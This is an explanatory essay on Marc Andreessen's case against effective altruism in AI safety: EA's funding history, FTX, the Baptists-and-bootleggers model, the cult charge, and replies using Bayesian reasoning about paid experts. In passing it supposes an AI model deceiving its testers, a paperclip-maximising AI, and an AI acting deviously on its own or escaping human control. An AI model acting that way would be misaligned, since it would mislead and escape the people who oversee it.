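# Marc Andreessen's case against effective altruism in AI safety, and the reply that funding does not settle the argument

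## Effective altruism, FTX and the money behind AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It began among philosophers at Oxford around 2009 and first focused on global poverty and health. Part of the movement now prioritizes AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Donors close to the movement have funded much of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

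Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies. Since 2023 he has described worry about AI catastrophe as a cult with rich backers.

### From malaria nets to AI

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to Giving What We Can, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, which they judge by the lives saved, or the good done, per dollar. Mosquito nets to prevent malaria became the standard example. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, applied the same thinking to choosing a career.

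This method can lead donors to causes very different from mosquito nets. Someone who ranks causes by expected benefit multiplies the size of a harm by how much a donation could reduce its probability. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save, in expectation, 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, and many effective altruists also count the generations who would otherwise never exist. The method's weak point is estimating the change in probability. A charity can test nets by handing them out in some villages but not others and counting the deaths, but no such trial is possible for extinction. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that funders must therefore rely on indirect indicators, which depend on the funders' own views of how AI will develop.

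Worry about AI is older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at any mental task. Around 2005 the institute turned to the dangers of such AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led a research centre on existential risk at Oxford, brought the subject to a wider public with his book *Superintelligence*. According to Campos and Schiff, the self-described rationalists, an online community around Yudkowsky's writings, grew together with the young effective altruism movement in the early 2010s. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, made AI safety a priority.

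Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a persistent critic of the movement, denies that this was a change of mind. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* she collects old forum posts by leading members. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs global poverty for anyone who takes the arguments seriously. A year earlier, another influential member had advised the careers organisation to talk about "lives saved" in public and let committed members hear about existential risk. The posts do show that several leaders ranked AI first while the movement publicly emphasised poverty, and that some of them preferred not to say so in public.

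They give much less support to her further claim that the poverty work was a decoy. Most of the money kept going to causes other than AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong that draws on public grant databases, estimates that AI safety received about $336 million of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given away, or 12%. The health giving also continued later. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced the new commitment from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's name since 2025. GiveWell, which looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, had committed $418 million in grants the year before.

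The belief that AI could destroy humanity also explains where many effective altruists work. Nolan and Forlini write that effective altruists have gravitated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they expect great benefits from AI but fear disaster unless someone finds a way to make advanced systems follow human instructions and values. A handful of companies carry out most AI research and development, so people who want to influence it have to be near those companies. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. After 2020, Amodei left to start Anthropic, a competitor, and Christiano left to start a research nonprofit.

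Some people in AI safety also criticize this closeness. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff report that some in the field think the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI and so made the danger worse. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

### Who paid, before and after November 2022

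Until 2015 the field depended on a few private donors. The investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's most important one. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, soon outspent every other donor. Most of its money still comes from the founders of Good Ventures, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants in this field at $330 million by 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, was second with about $53 million since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had given about $10 million.

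Sam Bankman-Fried was a latecomer to funding AI safety, but he spent quickly. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched a charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, in February 2022. By August, the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. That was roughly a quarter of the $132 million in total grants that Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* records for the fund. By comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. The $32 million may overstate what recipients kept, because it is based on the fund's list of grants and FTX's bankruptcy later forced many grantees to return money.

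In 2022 Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic, about fifteen times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety. This was FTX's largest payment in the field, and unlike a gift to a research nonprofit, it could earn a return. The administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold the shares in 2024 for much more than FTX had paid.

Bankman-Fried had adopted the idea of "earning to give", which he learned from MacAskill and which means choosing a lucrative career and donating the proceeds. He became one of the movement's largest donors. But he had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, draw on FTX customers' deposits, and when customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, the exchange could not pay them. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and the Future Fund closed. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023, and in March 2024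 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Weiss-Blatt puts the sum he stole from customers and investors at $10 billion.

The collapse removed a donor who had been active for less than a year, but the main donor remained. For 2024 the LessWrong post lists $111.2 million of AI safety funding from all the sources it tracks, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The funder's own figure is far higher. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of the programme gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Part of the gap for 2024 probably exists because the larger figure includes security work and the training and recruiting of new researchers. Some grants may also never have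 appeared in the public database. Either way, outsiders who add up published grants are likely to underestimate the total.

AI has meanwhile become a much larger part of this funder's work. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI safety received about a third. The earlier share was 12%, although the two percentages are based on slightly different definitions of AI safety.

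*AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists roughly $550 million in funding for 2025 and attributes about $400 million of it to Coefficient Giving. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some money appears twice as it passes between funds, but no plausible correction would change which funder is dominant. The digest's forecasts for 2026 are more spread out, including $350 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Fortunes from the AI boom have begun to replace the lost crypto money, and Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* credits them with the movement's recovery.

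The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take AI existential risk seriously, and that these grants also built up a supply of trained staff who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

### The half-billion-dollar estimate

The first figure that critics of the movement took up came from Weiss-Blatt. In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, published in Techdirt that December, she wrote that EA organisations had put half a billion dollars into the "AI existential risk" ecosystem since 2014. Her data came from the organisations' websites and two public collections of grant records, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from Tallinn's fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out spending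 on nearer-term problems such as jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation.

Her description of that scope matches the LessWrong post almost word for word, so she probably relied on it. In the version updated in January 2025, the post's totals for the same four funders add up to about $430 million. Half a billion is a generous rounding of the published grants, but it may not be an exaggeration, given how far public records fell short of Open Philanthropy's own figure for 2024. Bankman-Fried's $32 million is about 7% of the $430 million, which makes him a real backer of AI safety but a minor one compared with Moskovitz and Tuna.

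The share of the field's money that the estimate covers depends on how broadly the field is defined. Three of her four funders still existed in 2024, and they supplied 73% of the total in the LessWrong post's list for that year. That list omits most of what companies and universities spend. The same post puts spending on the safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller firm, at about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). It also guesses that academic research contributes about as much as effective altruism does, even after a steep discount for work only loosely related to the dangers of advanced AI. EA donors have paid for most of the field's independent nonprofits, but if that guess is anywhere near right, they have paid for less than half of AI safety in the broad sense.

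Weiss-Blatt's follow-up, Techdirt's *2024*, raises her figure to $1.6 billion. According to an endnote, much of the increase came from including the $665 million that FLI had obtained by selling donated cryptocurrency, and from counting about $780 million from Open Philanthropy, including its grants for "global catastrophic risks" in general. Both additions make the total harder to interpret. FLI's money was largely a reserve, and the LessWrong post estimates the institute's AI safety grants for 2024 at only $5 million. Global catastrophic risks include pandemics, on which Open Philanthropy also works. By late 2025 the figure in circulation was "more than $1 billion". Fortune (2025) attributed to Weiss-Blatt both this figure and a list of donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

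These sums are large for a young research field but small for the AI industry. Anthropic alone had raised more than $7 billion in venture capital by the time of the LessWrong post.

### Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrowed the other half of his argument from a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle in the magazine *Regulation*. Yandle's example is the law that closes liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the law because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want it too, because it removes their legal competition on Sundays. The two groups don't have to meet, and a politician can publicly cite the Baptists' reasons while doing the bootleggers a favour.

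Yandle meant this to explain which rules succeed. A coalition with both a moral case and a commercial interest should do better than a group with only one of them, and the Baptists also help by watching for people who break the law. The resulting rule may also be bad. A special tax on Sunday sales might reduce drinking just as much, and the revenue could pay to treat alcoholics, but it would help the bootlegger less. Economists widely use the model to analyze coalitions, though nobody has tested it systematically as a general law.

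In this model, a bootlegger is someone who gains from the rule itself. A rich man who pays for the Baptists' handbills qualifies only if Sunday closing also brings him customers. In a 2014 book, Yandle and his co-author Adam Smith described a version in which bootleggers finance the Baptists, but there too the payer profits from the law. A list of donors and amounts is therefore not enough to apply the model to AI safety. It is also necessary to identify a particular rule, such as a licence for training large AI systems, and a donor or company that would earn more under it.

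The model also does not show whether the Baptists are right. The bootlegger earns the same amount whether Sunday drinking ruins families or does no harm.

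## Andreessen's argument: a cult, Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen made his case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay a16z published on its website in June 2023. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted later that month, he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington and Brussels, where alarmed people were being heard much more than calmer ones. Much of the essay deals with other fears, such as unemployment and censorship. The part on AI existential risk makes claims about both the technology and the people who worry about it, so a reply that addresses only his claims about the people is incomplete.

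### From benefits to motives

Andreessen begins the essay by defining AI as a computer program that people own and control, like any other. He argues that human intelligence improves almost everything from health to income and that AI will add to it, so people have a moral obligation to develop AI. This argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to slow AI development.

He then compares the alarm over AI with earlier moral panics over electric light, cars, radio and the internet. He grants that many new technologies have done harm and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but he argues that panic makes serious problems harder to deal with.

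He then asks who is demanding new AI laws, and introduces the Baptists and bootleggers. After several paragraphs about them, he adds that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He promises to consider their arguments on the merits, and makes two objections to the idea that AI might kill everyone.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals and people fight because billions of years of evolution selected those that survived conflict, and that AI has no such history. People build it out of mathematics and code, so in his view it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

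Ben Thompson, who writes a technology newsletter, pressed Andreessen on this in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. Thompson raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the whole world, including people. Such a machine needs no evolved urge to dominate. Andreessen replied that the scenario is contradictory, because a machine clever enough to evade every human control would not be stupid enough to care only about paperclips. Thompson then asked whether Andreessen was himself separating intelligence from motivation by predicting a machine smarter than people with no will at all. Andreessen never quite answered. His reply about paperclips assumes that a clever AI would have better goals than making paperclips, but his essay says that AI has no goals.

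His other objection is that the claim is unscientific. He asks what hypothesis could be tested, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. By his account, people who fear AI mostly answer that nobody can prove it won't happen. When Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said that an AI would have to start doing devious things on its own initiative, such as building its own chip factories or hiring a hitman to kill him. He evidently accepts that events could prove him wrong, but he sees no measurable warning sign that would come earlier.

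Andreessen returns to motives only after making these objections. He says he would not normally question motives, but does so here because the position is unscientific and the people who hold it already call for violence, including airstrikes on data centres. He probably had in mind an article that Yudkowsky published in *Time* in March 2023. Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on training the largest AI systems, which governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. He did not call on private citizens to attack anyone, but he did accept some risk of war, and Andreessen can reasonably find that extreme.

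So Andreessen does more than attack motives, but he attacks them before he addresses the merits. He writes that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger, and only then promises to consider the arguments.

### Builders who confess

Discussing motives makes sense even after arguing the merits, because most people cannot judge the technical arguments about AI for themselves. When a leading researcher says he is frightened, they reasonably take his fear as evidence. Andreessen told Thompson that this amounts to an implicit appeal to authority. His remarks on motives are strongest as an attempt to explain why experts might warn of danger even if there were none.

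Andreessen attributes warnings from people who build or fund AI to vanity. In his view, saying that your own invention might end the world is a way to boast about its importance. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer agonised in public over his part in building the atomic bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have remarked that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Andreessen thinks the same motive explains why people warn about AI and carry on building it, and he advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words".

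The mismatch is real, but vanity is only one possible explanation. Nolan and Forlini reported that many effective altruists joined AI companies hoping to make the technology safer from inside. A person with that plan would also warn about AI and keep building it. Some people have also acted on their warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind modern AI, left Google a month before the essay appeared so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Bostrom never built AI, so vanity about building it cannot explain his views.

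Andreessen also told Thompson that, vanity aside, inventors may understand a machine well and still be bad at predicting what it will do to society. His example is the nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and whose judgement outside physics he calls catastrophic. This is a fair reason not to defer to inventors, but it applies to hopeful inventors as much as to frightened ones. Thompson asked why anyone should listen to the co-founder of Netscape, the early web browser company, on such questions. Andreessen replied that he was one voice among many, arguing for humility and for taking one step at a time.

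### A wider meaning for "bootlegger"

Andreessen's second explanation is money. He writes that universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay people to attack AI, and that there is now a whole profession of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers who "are paid to be doomers". He concludes that some of the apparent Baptists are bootleggers.

This stretches Yandle's model, in which the bootlegger profits from the rule itself. Andreessen says bootleggers win "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". (Regulatory capture means an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it.) A researcher on an Open Philanthropy grant gets none of these from an AI law. At most she gains from continued alarm, which might bring her another grant whether or not Congress passes anything. A law that removed the danger could put her out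 of work.

The wider definition also groups together people who disagree. AI ethicists mostly work on present harms such as biased software, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Their salaries can hardly explain a belief in AI catastrophe, because they don't hold that belief. Andreessen describes this split himself later in the essay, where he says that concern about hate speech and misinformation branched off from the older worry about killer AI, to the frustration of the people who had started with it.

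The remaining argument is an ordinary point about conflicts of interest. Someone who earns a living by studying a danger has a reason to overstate it, and listeners should take that into account. This is sound, but it doesn't depend on Yandle's theory, and it applies equally to people who earn their living by investing in AI.

Andreessen stayed closer to the original model a few months later. In a late 2023 interview with the economics writer James Pethokoukis, published as *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he describes the Baptists as writers and "science-fiction-oriented people" who truly believe what they say. The bootleggers are now a small set of big companies and their chief executives, and no longer include researchers on grants. He says they want rules so expensive to follow that only two, three or four firms can comply, which would leave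 those firms with a permanent cartel.

This version is much stronger because Andreessen names people who could profit from a rule. He pointed to the AI Safety Summit that the British government was hosting, but did not say which rule he meant. The summit produced a declaration and no licensing law. He could have cited Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. Such a licence might well hold back smaller competitors.

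His main precedent in both the essay and the interview is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. He writes that the Baptists wanted to break up "too big to fail" banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but the big banks took control of the law that was supposed to do this and are now much larger than before. In the interview with Pethokoukis, he adds that only a few large firms can afford to follow complicated rules, so the rules keep out new competitors.

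The banks' growth is weak evidence that the Act caused it, because several of the largest had already expanded in 2008, two years before the Act, by taking over failing rivals. The general worry that regulation favors big companies is still reasonable, since they can often bear its cost more easily than small ones.

The people who wanted to restrain the banks were nevertheless right that large banks could bring down the economy, as had just happened. Andreessen allows for this, writing that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". If so, his argument is a reason to check which companies an AI bill would favour, but not a reason to think that AI is safe.

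### The cult charge

Andreessen argues that vanity and money cannot explain everyone who fears AI, and he explains the rest through religion. California is famous for its cults, he writes, citing the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, and "AI risk" has become another. He says it has drawn in fringe characters, respected people from the industry and many rich donors, including Bankman-Fried until his fall. In his view, the members sound so extreme because they have worked themselves into a frenzy, and outsiders should not assume they have secret knowledge.

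Andreessen says the group has a "full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs", but he describes only beliefs. His evidence is Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, with his own comments inserted in brackets. Millenarians expect a transformation of society that will change everything. They think only dramatic events can alter the world, and that a devoted group will bring the change about or survive it. They expect a purified world after the disaster, in which the believers get their reward.

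The description partly fits people who worry about AI existential risk. They do expect AI to transform the world, and some call for drastic measures. But the reward for believers fits badly, because if AI kills everyone, it also kills the people who predicted it. Andreessen suggests in brackets that the believers will at least be "acknowledged to have been correct all along", but that is true of anyone who makes a correct forecast.

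A sociologist would also ask how the group treats its members. Many sociologists avoid the word "cult" and speak of new religious movements. Janja Lalich, who does use it, compared Heaven's Gate with a small Marxist party in her book *Bounded Choice* (2004). She looked for a charismatic authority, a belief system that promises a complete transformation, formal systems of control such as rules and punishments, and social pressure to conform. Andreessen's definition covers only the belief system. He names no leader whom members must obey and describes no rules, punishments or obstacles to leaving. A particular household or organisation might meet Lalich's conditions, but they are hard to apply to a whole field whose members work for competing companies, universities and government offices and argue in public over, for example, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

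Even a group that met every condition could be right about AI. The forecasters' social habits are no substitute for examining the evidence for their forecast. Their resemblance to older apocalyptic movements does justify some initial suspicion, because those movements have often been wrong about the end of the world. But that record is less informative than it looks, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Many older prophets also relied on scripture or revelation, whereas a forecast about AI rests at least partly on claims about machines that other people can examine.

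The comparison also applies to some optimists. Andreessen expects AI to be perhaps the best thing civilisation has ever created, and writes that it could make everything people care about better. Thompson and Pethokoukis, interviewers who both said they largely agreed with him, each told him that this sounded like the kind of sweeping vision he condemns in others. Andreessen answered both with a phrase from the economist Brad DeLong, "slouching towards utopia", by which he means gradual improvement by imperfect people. This answer distinguishes him from those he criticises more in how he expects change to come than in how much change he expects.

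The cult explanation therefore depends on his earlier objections. Group psychology would be a plausible explanation for the fear of AI if there were no evidence behind that fear, but there is little need for such an explanation if the evidence is better than he thinks.

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who defends effective altruism, gave a different reply in *Fortune* in November 2025, saying that the movement is a cult that saves lives. This works well against someone who dismisses the whole movement, because its donations for malaria nets have measurable results. It is a much weaker defense of AI safety, where nobody can count the lives saved. It also answers a broader charge than the one in the 2023 essay, which calls "AI risk" the cult and never uses the words "effective altruism", so readers have to connect the two through Bankman-Fried.

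### What Andreessen said before and after

Andreessen does not seem to have connected FTX with AI at first. He discussed both on a podcast, Moment of Zen's *E1 w/ Marc Andreessen on SBF/FTX, Twitter, and Open AI/Chat GPT* (2022), about six weeks after the exchange went bankrupt. The published running order includes a comparison of FTX with Enron and Theranos, two earlier corporate scandals, and the question of whether Bankman-Fried could redeem himself. Whether AI should be open or closed comes up forty minutes later, and nothing in the list connects the two subjects. Six months later, Andreessen described Bankman-Fried in the essay as a donor to the AI risk cult.

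In his interview with Thompson that June, Andreessen also traced the cult to the idea of the singularity, a moment when computers become smarter than all people and the future becomes impossible to predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned this idea into a hopeful prophecy, which Andreessen said Bostrom and his successors then turned into a prophecy of disaster. He compared such "totalizing" hopes and fears with communism and Nazism. His account of where these ideas came from has some basis, since Yudkowsky's institute began by trying to speed AI up.

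He widened the attack in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a 5,000-word defence of growth and free markets. Fortune (2023) described it as a sequel to the June essay that took the same themes to new extremes and ended in a list of enemies. 404 Media quoted the manifesto as saying that these enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". It lists "existential risk" with sustainability, social responsibility and tech ethics among the names of a "demoralization campaign" that has supposedly lasted six decades. Such a long list makes worry about AI look like one more case of hostility to technology, and obscures the fact that many of the people who worry about AI work at AI companies.

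The manifesto's most notorious claim is that holding back AI is "a form of murder". Andreessen defended it to Pethokoukis with an argument from the economist Frédéric Bastiat, who warned that people notice a policy's visible effects and overlook the invisible ones. If AI would have led to new medicines, patients die because of the delay, and he thinks their deaths are as serious as a shooting. Effective altruists reason similarly when they count the people whom a catastrophe would kill or prevent from being born. Both sides count people nobody can identify, and their counts depend on estimates of what AI will do.

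A month later, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2023) reported that at least two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley saw the firing as an attack by the movement. Andreessen's comment that Saturday was one word, "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, a movement for the fastest possible technological progress whose name mocks effective altruism.

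Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reports that Andreessen reposted a thread of harsher criticism by other people. Matt Parlmer, the head of a manufacturing company, began the thread by telling "Doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot on a ridiculous stunt. An account called Beff Jezos replied that infiltration had always been effective altruists' plan and that nobody would trust them again. Sharing the thread suggests that Andreessen sympathised with it, but he did not write the claim that effective altruists had infiltrated OpenAI.

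By late 2024 he was focusing more on government and censorship. The description of The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* quotes him calling AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. This too goes back to the 2023 essay, where he warned that AI would become the "control layer" for everything and that a small group of "partisan social engineers" was trying to decide what it may say.

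In May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that human-level AI had arrived. This is compatible with what he wrote three years earlier, because he denied that AI would develop a will of its own but never that it would become very capable. In a June interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he still maintains that common fears of technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity.

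Andreessen's access to power has changed since 2023, when he complained that governments were listening to people frightened of AI. *Beyond P(doom)*, an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS about who will bear the costs of AI, introduces him as a member of the council that advises the President on science and technology.

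## The reply: who funds an argument does not show whether it is sound

Critics answered Andreessen's essay within days, and some shared his enthusiasm for AI. In *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, Point Nine, a venture capital firm that was itself investing in AI start-ups, agrees entirely with his account of the benefits. But it complains that his essay is "riddled with ad hominem arguments", because he psychoanalyses the people who are worried instead of answering them.

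The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* on 13 June 2023, a week after Andreessen's essay. It goes through the essay claim by claim, and much of it is about the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI 16 AI in the UK*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, thought some of Patel's answers missed but others showed very effectively how Andreessen contradicted himself. Mowshowitz adds that Andreessen soon blocked Patel on Twitter.

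Matthew Adelstein, the blogger who joked about a cult that saves lives, made this reply two years later. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes him answering David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had blamed public distrust of AI on rich effective altruists. Adelstein said that if some wealthy people think a risk is serious, that is no argument against it.

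He is right, but he had just said that AI developers themselves put the chance of human extinction at a few percent. Point Nine likewise lists Nick Bostrom, Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Hawking and others as "great minds" who have described the danger. Both give weight to what certain people believe, so readers may reasonably ask what those people stand to gain.

### Three fallacies in the dispute

Guilt by association means rejecting a claim because of who else holds, funds or promotes it. Andreessen invites this mistake when he names Bankman-Fried among the donors to the AI risk "cult". Bankman-Fried took his customers' deposits, but that is not evidence about AI. His foundation also paid for work on preventing pandemics, and his fraud is no reason to think pandemics are harmless. The fraud is relevant to other questions, such as how well the leaders of effective altruism judge their donors.

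The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of the evidence for it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen traces the fear of AI from the Greek myth of Prometheus, who brought fire to mankind, to *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. He concludes that modern people need not panic as their ancestors did. But he concedes in the same passage that fire can burn down whole cities, so the myth contained an accurate warning.

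Andreessen's comparison with apocalyptic cults has the same weakness. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published the essay with his own annotations, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that telling people they are in a cult does not answer whether AI will do so.

Circumstantial ad hominem is dismissing an argument because the arguer has an interest in its conclusion. The example here is Andreessen's remark that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and that their statements should be "processed appropriately". That could mean trusting their opinions less, which is often sensible, but it is a fallacy if it means ignoring their arguments.

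### What a paid witness is worth

Suppose a researcher with a grant from Open Philanthropy publishes an experiment in which an AI model deceives its testers, and includes the code. Other laboratories can repeat the experiment, and if they get the same result, the source of the grant no longer matters much. Now suppose she says on television that she is frightened after ten years in the field. Most viewers cannot check whether her fear is justified, so they have to decide how far to trust her, and her funding is relevant to that.

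Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much difference her funding could make. It divides the probability of hearing a warning about a real risk by the total probability of hearing a warning:

P(real | warning) = P(real) × P(warning | real) ÷ [P(real) × P(warning | real) + P(not real) × P(warning | not real)]

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is real. A disinterested expert would have an 80% chance of warning about the risk if it is real and a 20% chance if it is not. If the expert warns about it, the listener should raise the 10% estimate to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

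A paid expert might warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.8 if it is not, because her job depends on raising alarm either way. Her warning raises the same listener's belief from 10% to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. She is only 1.125 times as likely to warn when the risk is real as when it is not, compared with four times for the disinterested expert.

The paid expert's warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it does not lower a listener's estimate below 10%. It would do so only if she were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. A listener who put the probability of danger at 31% and then learns that the expert was paid should lower that estimate to about 11%, because the payment weakens the evidence for danger without adding any evidence against it.

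How much to discount an expert's view because of her funding depends on whether her income would change if she reached the opposite conclusion. Andreessen writes that universities pay people to attack AI, and links to a Stanford page about a report on the progress and risks of AI. Jacobs objected that the researchers behind the report already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern. A professor who keeps her salary whatever she concludes is much closer to a disinterested expert than a campaigner whose organisation exists to warn about AI.

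Some witnesses even have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an employee with shares in an AI company would warn of a risk with probability 0.3 if it is real and 0.05 if it is not. Her warning should raise a 10% belief in the risk to 40%, more than the disinterested expert's did. Andreessen suggests that such insiders may act from vanity or the hope of a government-protected cartel. Those motives would reduce the 40% figure, but only if he could show that they are common.

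### When money chooses the arguments

Funding can also mislead people even when every expert is honest. Imagine ten disinterested experts with the same reliability as before (0.8 and 0.2), who form their opinions independently. A donor looks for one who is worried and pays to publicise her views. If the risk is real, the donor will almost certainly find one. If it is not, the probability that at least one is worried is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. A listener who hears only her, and knows how the donor chose her, should raise their probability that the risk is real from 10% to about 11%. This is the same small increase as for the paid expert, although no expert here changed her opinion for money.

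Funding can affect which arguments get developed. This is a more serious problem for the reply than the paid witness, because it also affects arguments that people can check. The case for AI existential risk depends on many separate judgements, such as how quickly AI will improve, how training shapes its behaviour and whether developers will notice faults in time. A reader could check every published argument for danger, find no mistake, and still reach the wrong conclusion because nobody had a grant to develop the best counterarguments.

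There is some reason to suspect this bias in independent AI safety groups, since donors close to effective altruism have funded most of them. Roytburg reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose map of these groups has hundreds of entries, calls them an "inflated ecosystem" built from the top down. Adelstein finds the ecosystem "more fragmented and less sinister", and Roytburg notes that the groups share similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. This answers a charge of conspiracy well, but it is a weaker answer to a charge of selection, because the ten experts in the example never coordinated either. Hundreds of organisations that share the same few donors provide less independent confirmation than hundreds with separate donors would.

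The bias does not show which side is right, though, and finding the missing arguments would correct it. A listener who learned what all ten experts thought would no longer be misled by the donor's choice. Surveys of a whole field are therefore more informative than the views of the experts who appear most often in the news, and a funder who wants to know the truth should also pay capable critics. Optimists have money too. AI companies and their investors can also pay for research and publicity, so the public hears only a selection of each side's arguments.

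### Lewis's rule and Andreessen's two objections

The writer C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why opponents are wrong without first showing that they are. In a 1940s essay of that title, he invented Ezekiel Bulver, who as a boy hears his father make a point about triangles and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that there is no need to refute an argument.

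Lewis also gave the example of a man who claims to have a large bank balance. Speculating about wishful thinking will not show whether the claim is true. One has to add up the figures. Lewis accepted psychological explanations of a mistake, but only after the arithmetic had shown that there was one.

Andreessen follows this order, raising his objections about goals and testing before he discusses vanity, pay and cults, except for an early remark about bootleggers on salaries and grants. Point Nine unfairly says that his only comment on the issue itself is that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, which leaves out his argument about evolution and his whole objection about testing.

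Some of Andreessen's critics are open to the same complaint. Mowshowitz began his own point-by-point rebuttal but gave it up, partly because he doubted that Andreessen believed the arguments, and instead wrote an essay about what might lie behind them. By Lewis's rule, that explanation should also come only after someone has shown that the arguments are bad.

Patel answers the claim that people control AI by arguing that building something does not guarantee control over it, as a programmer like Andreessen should know. The engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. Patel also mentions the virologists in Wuhan, but this is a weaker example because nobody has established that the Covid pandemic began in their laboratory. Chernobyl alone shows that a machine can do enormous harm without being alive or wanting anything. Patel adds that AI could become more powerful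 than any human, which would make losing control of it worse.

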